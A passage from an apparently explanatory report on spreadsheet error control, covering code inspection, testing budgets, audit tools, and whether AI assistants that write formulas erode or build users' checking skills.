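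For critical workbooks, Panko recommends a more demanding method, code inspection, in which several people go through a program together and then search it separately for errors, because a team finds more errors than one person can. Inspectors should work for no more than about an hour at a time and cover about 100 lines an hour. At that pace, each inspector would need three and a half hours for the 351 unique formulas in Pryor's example. Panko admits that nobody has established the right pace for spreadsheets.

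He expects testing to take 20 to 40% of the resources spent on developing a spreadsheet. Software companies devote about that share or more to testing, and remove roughly 90% of errors before they release a program. When researchers asked spreadsheet developers whether they did the same, a typical answer was that doing so would be crazy.

AI makes this kind of budget misleading. A 30% budget allows three hours of checking for a workbook that takes ten hours to build by hand, but only three minutes if an agent builds it in ten minutes, even though there are just as many formulas to check. A firm would do better to base checking time on the number of unique formulas and the importance of the result.

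Software that searches for suspicious patterns is cheaper, but in Anderson's study such programs caught only 27% of the errors he had seeded. Good working practices may do more. *In Pursuit of Spreadsheet Excellence* (2008) reports that Powell and colleagues audited five organisations and found no errors in one organisation's spreadsheets, which they called "works of art". The auditors may have missed some, but the result suggests that low error rates are possible in ordinary business.

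The case for these controls rests mainly on past failures and experience with software. None of the studies described here compared similar organisations with and without reconciliation, or tested any of these controls on workbooks built by AI.

### Does using an assistant build skill or erode it?

Over several years, AI could also change people's skills. Thorne and Collins warn that it may weaken the judgement that informal checking depends on. They cite the self-report survey by Lee and colleagues and a 2024 paper in which Sarkar and colleagues argue that delegating to trusted systems erodes critical thinking. Neither source shows how AI affects a person's ability to read or test formulas.

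People who let an agent write every formula may lose some skill because they get less practice. They also have fewer occasions to ask coworkers for help or take apart their files, which is how several of Xia and colleagues' participants had learned. If beginners never build anything themselves, a firm may eventually run out of people who can review important workbooks.

An assistant could also teach. It can explain an unfamiliar function at any hour, including to people who would be embarrassed to ask a colleague. One participant in the Pista study felt they were learning what the formulas did. Dependence also existed before AI, as the manager with a "spreadsheet person" had been avoiding difficult formulas for years.

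Losing practice in writing formulas might also matter less than people fear, since 250 hours of practice made no clear difference to error rates in Panko and Sprague's comparison. Practice in finding errors seems more valuable, because Teo and Lee-Partridge found that people got better at finding errors with practice. Someone who stops writing formulas but regularly checks them might therefore remain a good reviewer. This is a guess, because none of these studies followed people who used an assistant for months and then tested them without it.

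To estimate how much a loss of skill could matter, suppose the correction rate of the professional in the earlier calculation falls to the student's 63% over several years, while the assistant's error rate falls from 5% to 0.5%. If she still checks all 100 formulas, the average number of errors left drops from 1.05 to about 0.2, so the better model more than makes up for her lost skill. But if her workbooks also grow to 1,000 formulas and she checks them all, the average is 1.85, which is higher than when she started.

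Firms that want to keep this skill could adapt a method Panko describes, in which programmers keep detailed records of their own work, including their errors. The results usually shock them, but they get better at estimating how much testing they need. A firm could put known errors into copies of generated workbooks, ask people to check them, and show each person what they missed. Checkers would get feedback they rarely get in ordinary work, and the firm would learn its own correction rate instead of relying on one from a 2007 experiment.
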